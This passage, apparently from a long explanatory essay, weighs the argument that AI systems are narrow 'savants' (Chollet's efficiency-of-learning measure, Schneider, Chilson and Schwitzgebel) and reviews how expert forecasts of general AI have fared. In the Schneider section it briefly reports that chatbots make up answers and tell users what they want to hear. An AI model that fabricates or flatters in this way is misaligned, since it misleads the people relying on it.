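Mitchell's warning that names can mislead has held up better. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell applies his point to AI tests. When machines outscored hired workers on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, news outlets reported that computers were getting better than people at reading. But machines can do well on many such tests by using shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that give the right answer for the wrong reason. An argument that a set of scores adds up to general intelligence should still be convincing with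 the names of the tests removed.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) offers a way to measure general intelligence, which Bundy and Mitchell do not. Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, begins with a mistake that earlier researchers made about chess. In 1973 Allen Newell observed that human chess players plan, evaluate, learn in several ways and redefine the situation as they go. Researchers assumed that a machine would need these general abilities to play well, but Deep Blue won without them.

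Chollet argued that it is a mistake to treat skill as a sign of the process that normally produces it. A strong human chess player must have learned the game, using abilities that could have gone into learning something else. A machine's developers can give it the same skill by writing knowledge into the system or by training it on more data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores the right action for a huge number of video-game situations and, in a new situation, copies the action from the most similar one. With unlimited data, the table could master the game but would have almost no ability to deal with anything unfamiliar. Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, trained on 45,000 years of play, beat top players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions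 had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some averaging and a weight for how much we value each task, a task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

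- **Priors** are the share of that program's information that the system already has before it starts training on the task.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that the system receives during training and has not yet absorbed, added up over every step. If a slow learner needs the same lesson again, the lesson counts again, so the total can exceed 1.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share that is still missing if you have both the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that gets everything right in training. (Chollet's verbal definition calls this the share "explained" by those two things, but the formula measures what they leave unexplained.)

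The third quantity is a task's difficulty, which is high when the simplest rule that fits past examples is a poor guide to new ones. In one of Chollet's examples, a system has to label points on a line as true or false. In the training data, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. A very short rule fits both points by labeling anything above zero as true, but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labeled the test point correctly.

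Suppose that two systems, A and B, both score 90% on a new game. Each starts with a fifth of the information it needs, and half of the solution goes beyond the simplest lesson of the training material. A absorbs the missing four-fifths on its first pass through that material. B absorbs nothing until its sixth pass, so its experience is 6 × 0.8, or 4.8. A third system, C, also scores 90%, but only because its developers wrote in 95% of the solution beforehand, leaving at most 5% for C to work out.

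| System | Score | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 90% | 0.20 | 4.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| C | 90% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

A leaderboard would show A, B and C tied, but by Chollet's measure A is five times as intelligent as B and ten times as intelligent as C, at least on this game.

These numbers are invented, and nobody could calculate the real ones for a large AI system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet accepts that it would be impractical to measure prior knowledge fully. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, on tasks that are new to both the systems and their developers, and he designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose.

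### Does slow learning matter?

One reply is that Chollet has measured something real but narrower than intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" but doubts that it is the whole of it. Chollet does not present his definition as the only valid one.

If general AI is defined as a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work, a slow learner qualifies once it has finished learning. System B only has to learn the game once before its owners can make a million copies, whereas many years of surgical training produce one surgeon. Drexler likewise separates learning from competence and points out that developers can spread the cost of learning across many systems.

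Copying does not help with a new task, though, and a skeptic can reply that real work always involves something new. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an online essay from November 2025, makes this argument. Its main example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. After learning from human games, AlphaStar played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. Some top players also suspected that AlphaStar, which was no longer learning, stopped climbing the rankings because the few people at its level kept meeting it and worked out how to beat it.

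This is a good argument about AlphaStar. It is harder to apply to a language model, which has an enormous amount of general knowledge and can often learn a new task from instructions and a few examples. Chollet counts that knowledge as priors, which lowers the model's result. But an adult learning a new board game from its rulebook also relies on years of reading and playing other games. Chollet addresses this by excluding acquired knowledge from his test, which allows a fair comparison of learning ability. The test is less useful for judging whether a machine could do an accountant's job, because that job depends on acquired knowledge.

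In the same essay, the author asked why, if language models could generalize, none of them had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. AI systems have since proved open problems in mathematics, so by the author's own test the evidence now favors the view that they can generalize. The proofs are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that machines adapt slowly, because a mathematical problem, unlike an opponent, does not change while a machine works on it.

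### Machines that write savants

Chollet also separates the process of intelligence from its products. When an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution as a program, only the engineer is intelligent. On this view, Deep Blue was a product of its IBM designers' intelligence.

An older reply to the savant critique, familiar from online debates about AI, uses the same distinction. People can write a narrow program for any sufficiently well-specified problem, so a machine that was as good at programming could too, perhaps doing in minutes what took people years. If asked to play chess or design an antenna, it would write a program for the task. The machine would not be a savant, even though each program it wrote would be. It would also supply the most important part of Drexler's collection, the service that develops new services.

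Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision, now fit much of this description. Given the rules of a board game, a coding agent can write a program to play it, test the program against earlier versions and fix what goes wrong. The agent can start from the rulebook, whereas Lenat had to describe *Traveller* to Eurisko by hand, in 146 concepts.

A chess program would be weak evidence, however, because many good ones are public and an agent may largely be recalling them. A fairer test would use a game invented after the agent's training ended and record how much help the agent needed. Some narrow programs also depend on data that hardly exists. The 2025 essay gives the example of psychotherapy, where privacy keeps almost all sessions unrecorded. An agent would therefore lack the recordings needed to train a therapist program, but so would a human programmer.

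The biggest limitation is that the problem must be "sufficiently well-specified". A school that asks for a better timetable has not yet decided whether the math department's complaints matter more than the bus company's. Much of a programmer's job is finding out such priorities, and some of it is telling clients that they have asked for the wrong thing. A skeptic could accept that coding agents can write a savant for any specified problem and still argue that people have to specify it. The skeptic would then have to fall back on the search-space claim, because the original complaint about Deep Blue, that it could only play chess, does not apply to a machine that can write a new program for each new game.

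### Strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the comparison with savants. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they also make up answers, tell users what they want to hear and sometimes behave erratically. Schneider still counts them as general intelligences because they bring together different subjects and kinds of input, such as text and images, and respond flexibly to new situations. This is not a demanding standard, since dogs and octopuses also meet it.

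According to Schneider, chatbots lack "strict AGI", meaning behavior that matches a normal human's across cognitive tasks. They may never have it, because even if developers fixed every deficit, they would still have to make the systems worse at many things to match a human, and Schneider sees no reason why they would. AI could therefore go from savant to superhuman without ever resembling a person, and anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning sign would miss the change.

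Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many different kinds of goals in many different settings, and they argue that no single number can capture it without arbitrary choices. They call AI "strange" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses, unlike that of humans, is unfamiliar to us, so we should expect even a very capable system to fail at some tasks that look easy. A bizarre mistake on one task or a small range of tasks is therefore not enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test does not establish broad ability, because the test may track other abilities in people but we cannot assume that it does so in machines.

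Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is altered photographs that fool image classifiers. Critics such as Marcus have treated these errors as proof that the classifier never learned the concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Optical illusions also fool nearly everyone, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

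The comparison with illusions is limited because people know about many of their illusions and can check a suspicious line with a ruler, while a classifier gives no sign that anything is wrong. Bundy's practical worry about machines operating outside their competence also still applies, since a hospital should care about a strange error whether or not it is evidence about intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Bundy that intelligence has many dimensions, but their argument exposes a problem with how skeptics use this idea. Without a single scale, neither a machine's worst dimension nor its best can show whether it is above or below us. Suppose a person scores 60 at each of proving theorems, writing software and coping with an unfamiliar office, and a machine scores 95, 90 and 20. With equal weights, the machine is ahead by 68 to 60. If the office counts for half and the other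 tasks for a quarter each, the person is ahead by 60 to 56, and there is no single correct weighting. But if the machine's office score rises to 65, it is ahead on every dimension and the weights no longer matter. The comparison is uncertain while the person and the machine are each ahead on some dimensions, but the fact that intelligence has many dimensions gives no reason to think this will continue.

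### How to test the savant critique

Skeptics have a reputation for changing their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied "that's not thinking". Chollet defends the critics, arguing that no single skill demonstrates intelligence in a machine except the skill of learning new ones. This defense is reasonable, but a critic could use it to dismiss any success after the fact. Proponents of the savant critique need to make predictions that could turn out wrong, and both sides should agree on the tests before seeing the results.

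One prediction of the critique is that a savant's performance will collapse when a familiar task changes slightly. The machine should be compared with people facing the same change. If its score drops from 95% to 60% on reworded or rearranged problems while people's scores drop from 90% to 86%, the machine was probably relying on something specific to the original version. If both drop by about the same amount, the change only made the problems harder.

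If the critique is right, performance should also depend on how much similar material the system has trained on. Researchers can check this, as Chollet recommends, with tasks written after training ended and kept from the developers. A savant should do badly on these or need far more examples than a person. A machine that learned a wide variety of such tasks about as quickly as people would be strong evidence against the critique, even if it made some ridiculous mistakes.

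Bundy's point about integration leads to a simple numerical test. Suppose a job requires three skills, and a system succeeds at each of them 95% of the time when tested separately. If its failures are independent and combining the skills adds no difficulty, it should complete the whole job about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A success rate near 86% would suggest that the system can combine the skills. A rate of 40% would suggest that it has a collection of separate abilities, if people with similar scores on the separate skills did much better on the whole job.

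A fourth test is to check how far improvement spreads when developers fix a weakness. Suppose they collect 100 of a system's failures in everyday planning and train it until it handles all of them. Testers then write 100 new planning problems of the same kinds, and some others that require common sense in an unrelated area. If the system passes only the original 100, the training has added skill without generalization, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. Improvement on the new planning problems would show that the system had learned something about planning. Mitchell's argument gives us least reason to expect improvement in the unrelated area as well. If that happened repeatedly, it would be hard to keep arguing that progress on narrow tasks is not progress toward general intelligence.

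## Timelines of ten to a hundred years and how expert dates have fared

The long timeline is one of many forecasts of general AI. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, so we can already check some of them.

"Ten to a hundred years" is a loose summary of estimates from many people, who often had different machines in mind. Some of the shorter estimates come from email interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted between 2011 and 2013. Kruel asked people to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). Pei Wang, who was trying to build a general-purpose AI, answered 2020, 2030 and 2050. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, answered 2020, 2030 and 2040. But Wang was thinking of a machine that worked on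 roughly the same principles as the human mind and didn't require it to match human abilities, so he and Hall gave the same 50% date for different events.

Kruel also interviewed Michael Littman, an academic who studies learning by trial and error, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, whose 50% date was 2028. William Uther, a computer scientist, rejected the question and gave no date. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona doubted that anyone wanted a machine to be a complete, autonomous scientist, and expected a few more decades of building assistants. He thought sixty years of AI had shown that generality is hard and specialization is easy, which is close to the savant critique.

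Senior academics tended to give later dates. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled leading researchers who had been named Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that the survey went to 193 Fellows and that Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were among those who replied. Of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

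Skeptics often cite this poll, but Etzioni asked about an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A Fellow could have expected general AI in 2035 and still chosen "more than 25 years" for such an intellect. That answer also covers any date from 2041 on, however distant.

The latest dates come from Martin Ford, who interviewed 23 prominent figures in AI for the 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*. Ford asked each of them for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance that someone had built general AI. Only 18 answered, and only two let Ford print their names beside their guesses. According to The Verge (2018), those two gave the earliest and latest dates, 2029 from Kurzweil (11 years after 2018) and 2200 from Brooks (182 years). The average was 2099 (81 years), and would still be about 2093 without Brooks's answer.

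### What the surveys asked

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. But 72 of the 170 respondents had been at a conference on general AI, and people who choose to work on general AI probably expect it sooner than most of their colleagues. Only 29 respondents were among the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

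Later surveys went to authors at major AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that drew 352 responses, 21% of those contacted. It defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which machines working without human help could do every task better than people and at lower cost. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 50% date of 2060 from a 2019 survey. It also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance. A 2022 survey again produced 2060. The forecast date therefore hardly changed over six years in which AlphaGo won its match and language models began writing passable prose.

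The 50% date moved a great deal the following year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023, and the 1,714 who answered this question put the date at 2047. ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys. Nothing else in the series suggests that researchers were gradually converging on an answer, so the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT's abilities surprised them as much as everybody else.

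The same survey contains the best evidence against taking any of these years literally. Grace and colleagues asked another 774 respondents when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every *task*.

The two dates seem incompatible, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one big one, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They suggest that some respondents may have thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have pictured actual adoption despite the instructions. The occupation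 question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, and these concrete examples may have made respondents think of difficulties.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead), and the other half estimated the years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away (about 2057) with fixed years, but only 17 years away (about 2040) with fixed probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

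The headline date also comes from averaging and isn't a typical respondent's answer. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. If one researcher puts 90% on general AI by 2040 and another puts 10%, their average is 50%, although neither thinks the chances are even. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that individual answers in 2023 ranged from a few years to hundreds.

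80,000 Hours also reports two figures from this survey that are hard to reconcile. Respondents put a 25% chance on machines doing every task better or more cheaply than people by the early 2030s, but their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%. Different people answered the two questions, and their answers were combined in different ways. Still, a machine that can do every task can do AI research, so either the first figure was too high or the second was too low.

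### Newer surveys

Two newer surveys partly supersede this one. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of a 2024 survey of the same kind, and its title describes researchers as expecting advanced AI "sooner than we thought". The most recent comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a panel questioned in April and May 2026. It defined general AI in unusual detail, as a commercially available system that:

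- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100, and for the year if that happened, rather than asking directly when one would exist. The median expert gave a probability of 80%, with a median year of 2050, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047.

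The median date of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives this century, so it doesn't mean that experts expect general AI by 2050. Multiplying the medians, a rough method, gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). The overall 50% date would then be in the late 2050s.

That is later than the 2047 that conference authors gave in 2023, even though the institute's standard looks much easier, since it leaves out physical work and allows a system to fail at a tenth of the tasks. This does not show that experts have become more skeptical, because the groups differ and a majority of a panel may take years to agree that such a system exists. The same panel's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 had risen since the previous summer.

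| Asked in | Who answered | What had to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people, many from a general AI conference | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 conference authors | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2018 | 18 prominent figures in AI | Somebody builds general AI | 2099 (average) |
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | Machines do every or almost every human task | 2060 |
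| 2022 | 738 conference authors | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 conference authors | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| 2023 | 774 conference authors | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| 2026 | Expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that general AI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

Online forecasters have moved further than any of these groups. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for when the first general AI system would be announced moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

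### Why 76% is not a date

The AAAI also published a survey in March 2025. According to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve general AI. Skeptics have quoted this result more than any predicted date.

This is an opinion about a method. A researcher who expects somebody to find a better method in 2028 and build general AI with it in 2030 would answer "very unlikely" despite having a very short timeline. Another who thinks scaling will work, but only after seventy years of building chip factories and power stations, would answer "likely". The 76% figure doesn't measure how long it would take to find a better method.

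The result shows that the missing-idea hypothesis, or something close to it, was a mainstream view among AI researchers in early 2025. It is less clear what they were doubting, because AI companies change their methods as well as making their systems bigger. In late 2024 the companies began selling models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and each respondent had to decide whether that was a "current approach" or a new one.

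### Dates that came too early

The most famous predictions in AI were much too optimistic. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later, and the theorem took at least as long.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists several more. In 1965 Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent" machine in the twentieth century. In 1970 a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said he was misquoted. The roboticist Hans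 Moravec expected humanlike computers by around 2010.

After the success of their early programs, Simon and Newell seem to have assumed that the rest would follow at the same rate, and they dated their predictions accordingly. This is an example of Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. Still, a list of failed predictions that AI would arrive is a poor sample of all predictions about AI, because it leaves out people who said that something would take fifty years and then saw it happen in five.

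It also leaves out the skeptics who were right. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled people attending a series of lectures at University College London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) says that most of them expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take fifty years or more. No system had met that standard by 2022, fifty years later. Their forecast was much better than that of Minsky, who was then promising such a machine by 1978.

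In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. Over a third of them expected it 15 to 25 years later. That range is suspiciously convenient for predictors, because it is near enough to justify the research but far enough away that they may have retired by then. The experts' predictions also looked much like those of non-experts.

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study found that expert predictions about AI resembled both amateur predictions and those that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust the expert predictions, but it does not tell us whether they are too early or too late. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* slightly overstates the result when it says the study found experts no more accurate than the public, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived and could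 not be scored.

### Dates that came too late

In mathematics, experts made the opposite error and set their dates too late. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a date of about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven.

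Less than two years before the event, researchers predicted a date that was about 28 years too late, while Simon and Newell's chess prediction was 29 years too early. Because experts have erred in both directions, the old failures do not justify adding a few decades to an AI expert's forecast.

Amateur and professional forecasters did better but still expected progress to come too late. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd, a writer on AI who sat on that panel, gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, and calls that estimate "woefully off".

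Researchers also got the order of events wrong. In 2023 they expected that a machine could install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, a decade before one could solve a Millennium problem. The mathematics came first, and electricians still wire houses. This matters for the savant critique because experts who treat one achievement as a sign that another is close need to know which is harder for machines. Mitchell observed that things people do without much thought are often hardest for machines, which would have given the right order here.

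Older milestones have a more mixed record. Longterm Wiki lists the median dates from the 2016 survey as 2024 for language translation, 2027 for truck driving and 2053 for surgery. Translation arrived roughly on time. The same researchers expected machines to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was doing that in 2022. Driverless trucks carry freight on a few routes, but it looks doubtful that they will do the whole job better and more cheaply than a person by 2027.

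Todd has scored a larger set of recent forecasts, covering about eighteen months of progress, and concludes that nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would improve. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was still underestimating progress this spring. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI system would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. In early May, before the survey closed, a system reached 3.1 hours.

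According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Cautious forecasts held up best on the economy, where most people correctly expected no large effect on employment or output yet.

Forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman very quickly, have also been checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At the 75% rate, something the scenario expected in a year would take about sixteen months. The scenario's dates were too early by months, whereas the surveys' dates were off by decades.

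Eighteen months of surprises in the same direction is still a small sample. If forecasters missed a single speedup in progress, dozens of separate forecasts would all be too slow for the same reason. The benchmarks also measure the sort of work that AI companies have concentrated on, so although they directly test forecasts of scores, they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of general AI.

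### Brooks, Hinton and Marcus

Brooks has given skeptical dates that outsiders can check. Brooks defines general AI as an autonomous agent that operates in the world much as living things do, a stricter standard than most surveys use. Brooks (2017) thought it possible in principle but "far, far further away" than many pundits believed. To illustrate this, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course.

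That was a fair description in 2017. Coding agents now understand far more than a page, so this evidence no longer holds, and anyone who based a late date on it should have revised the date. Brooks's larger point does not depend on it, because a coding agent is still a long way from an independent creature that looks after itself in the physical world.

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he planned to score every new year until 2050. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would not arrive before 2048, and that one that understands its own existence, or understands people as a six-year-old does, would not arrive before 2050. He has done well on self-driving cars, which took much longer than carmakers had promised. He also predicted that something beyond deep learning would become AI's "next big thing" between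 2023 and 2027, and later counted large language models as a success. That score is generous, since a language model is a deep neural network. The most important predictions on the list are still more than twenty years from being tested.

Hinton, by contrast, shortened his estimate. He told CBS News in March 2023 that for years he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but that he now thought it might be 20 years or less. That May, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years "without much confidence". Two years later, according to PPC Land (2025), he expected superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of it within ten.

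Hinton's range had barely moved in calendar terms, although PPC Land called the change a significant acceleration. His range of 5 to 20 years from May 2023 is 2028 to 2043, and 4 to 19 years from April 2025 is 2029 to 2044. The later estimate was for superintelligence, a higher standard, so the steady dates could count as a modest shortening. Most of the change in his forecast had happened by the spring of 2023.

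Hinton's revision is not decisive, even though few people know more about neural networks. In 2016 he also said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists. In roughly the same period, he was too optimistic about a narrow system reading scans and, by his own account, too pessimistic about general AI. His change of mind does show that the progress of language models surprised a leading expert, and that he said so when he could easily have kept quiet.

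Marcus's number one prediction at a technology conference in Dubai in early December 2026 was that general AI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. The Turkish news agency defined general AI as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at a human level. Marcus said that current systems still lack reliability and deep understanding, and that venture capital had narrowed AI research to large language models over the past five years.

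Marcus's claim that general AI will not arrive in 2027 is much more modest than the claim that it is decades away. Somebody who expects it in 2029 could agree with him, and so could Brooks. If Marcus is right, that will count against people who expected general AI in 2027, but will do little to support a date of 2050 or 2100. Marcus has been less careful about intermediate steps. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that mathematics would progress rapidly, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The forecast came true in little more than a year.

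Older skeptical statements also tend to reappear as if they were new. Voss notes that in 2026 people were again circulating Chollet's 2024 remark that the focus on language models had set general AI back by five to ten years. Readers therefore need to check the date of a statement before treating it as a skeptic's current view.

### What expertise is good for

Predicting when general AI will arrive requires predicting how much money investors will spend, how fast factories will build chips, and what other people will discover. AI researchers don't necessarily have the knowledge to do this. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, declined to give Ford a date because it would depend on other people's discoveries. He gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, who on September 11, 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms. Leo Szilard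 read Rutherford's remarks the next morning, was annoyed, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, by Russell's count about 16 hours after Rutherford had spoken.

The story is a good warning against confident skepticism, but many experts have said "not for a long time" and been right, as Michie's respondents were. Russell concluded that it is futile to predict when such breakthroughs will happen, and that applies to early dates as much as to late ones.

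Experts also get very little feedback on their forecasts of general AI. A weather forecaster can check each forecast the next day, but the only dates for general AI that anyone has been able to check are those that passed without it arriving. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, likewise object that the field has no resolved forecasts with which to calibrate its methods. They find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted toward earlier dates. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence, though the methods are not fully independent, since everyone involved saw the same systems released.

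The answers also depend on which experts you ask. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found academics more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems first, but they also have money and reputations tied to rapid progress, and it is hard to say how much of the gap each explains. Ford suspected that age mattered too, because several of his interviewees were in their seventies and had lived through the field's earlier disappointments. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

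Expertise seems to help over short periods. In Todd's scoring, AI experts beat superforecasters at predicting events within eighteen months, presumably because they knew which methods were working. There is no good evidence that expertise helps over decades, so a forecast such as 2047 or 2099 deserves much less trust than the number of people behind it would suggest.

Experts' short-term forecasting records don't tell us whose long-term dates to adopt. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025's progress about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who at the time expected general AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company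 Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. The two could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about when general AI will arrive, because they disagree about how much those scores have to do with it.

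## The case that general AI is only a few years away

People who expect general AI soon can agree with the skeptics that something is still missing. They think AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI, so whatever is missing will turn up much sooner than it would if people had to find it alone. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training on broad data gives a model broad abilities.
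2. Agents built on such models can complete longer and longer tasks.
3. AI research consists largely of such tasks, so AI takes over more and more of it.
4. That research supplies whatever ideas general AI still needs.

The last step is the answer to the skeptics, because someone can accept the missing-idea hypothesis and still expect general AI by 2030. If AI systems can find the missing idea, their developers don't need to know it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for automated research in detail. Its 22 authors include Hinton, his fellow deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

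### Broad training and longer tasks

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argued that AI was already halfway to general AI and that the rest would mostly take "business-as-usual research and engineering". They were answering Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said general AI was about a decade away. They measured progress with a score out of 100, where 100 represents the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Khoja gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The second half could take more work than the first, though, because the missing abilities may be the hardest to build.

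In March 2025 Todd argued that four methods behind this breadth would keep producing progress through 2028, and so far all four have. They are the initial training on huge amounts of data, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for successful attempts), more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents.

Broad data may matter less from now on. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In math and coding, developers have avoided this limit by training models on their own successful attempts. A computer can check a proof or a program in moments, but a biology experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. Past progress is therefore good evidence that broad training produces broad ability, but that evidence applies less well to the methods now driving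 progress.

The evidence on longer tasks comes mainly from a measure that rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

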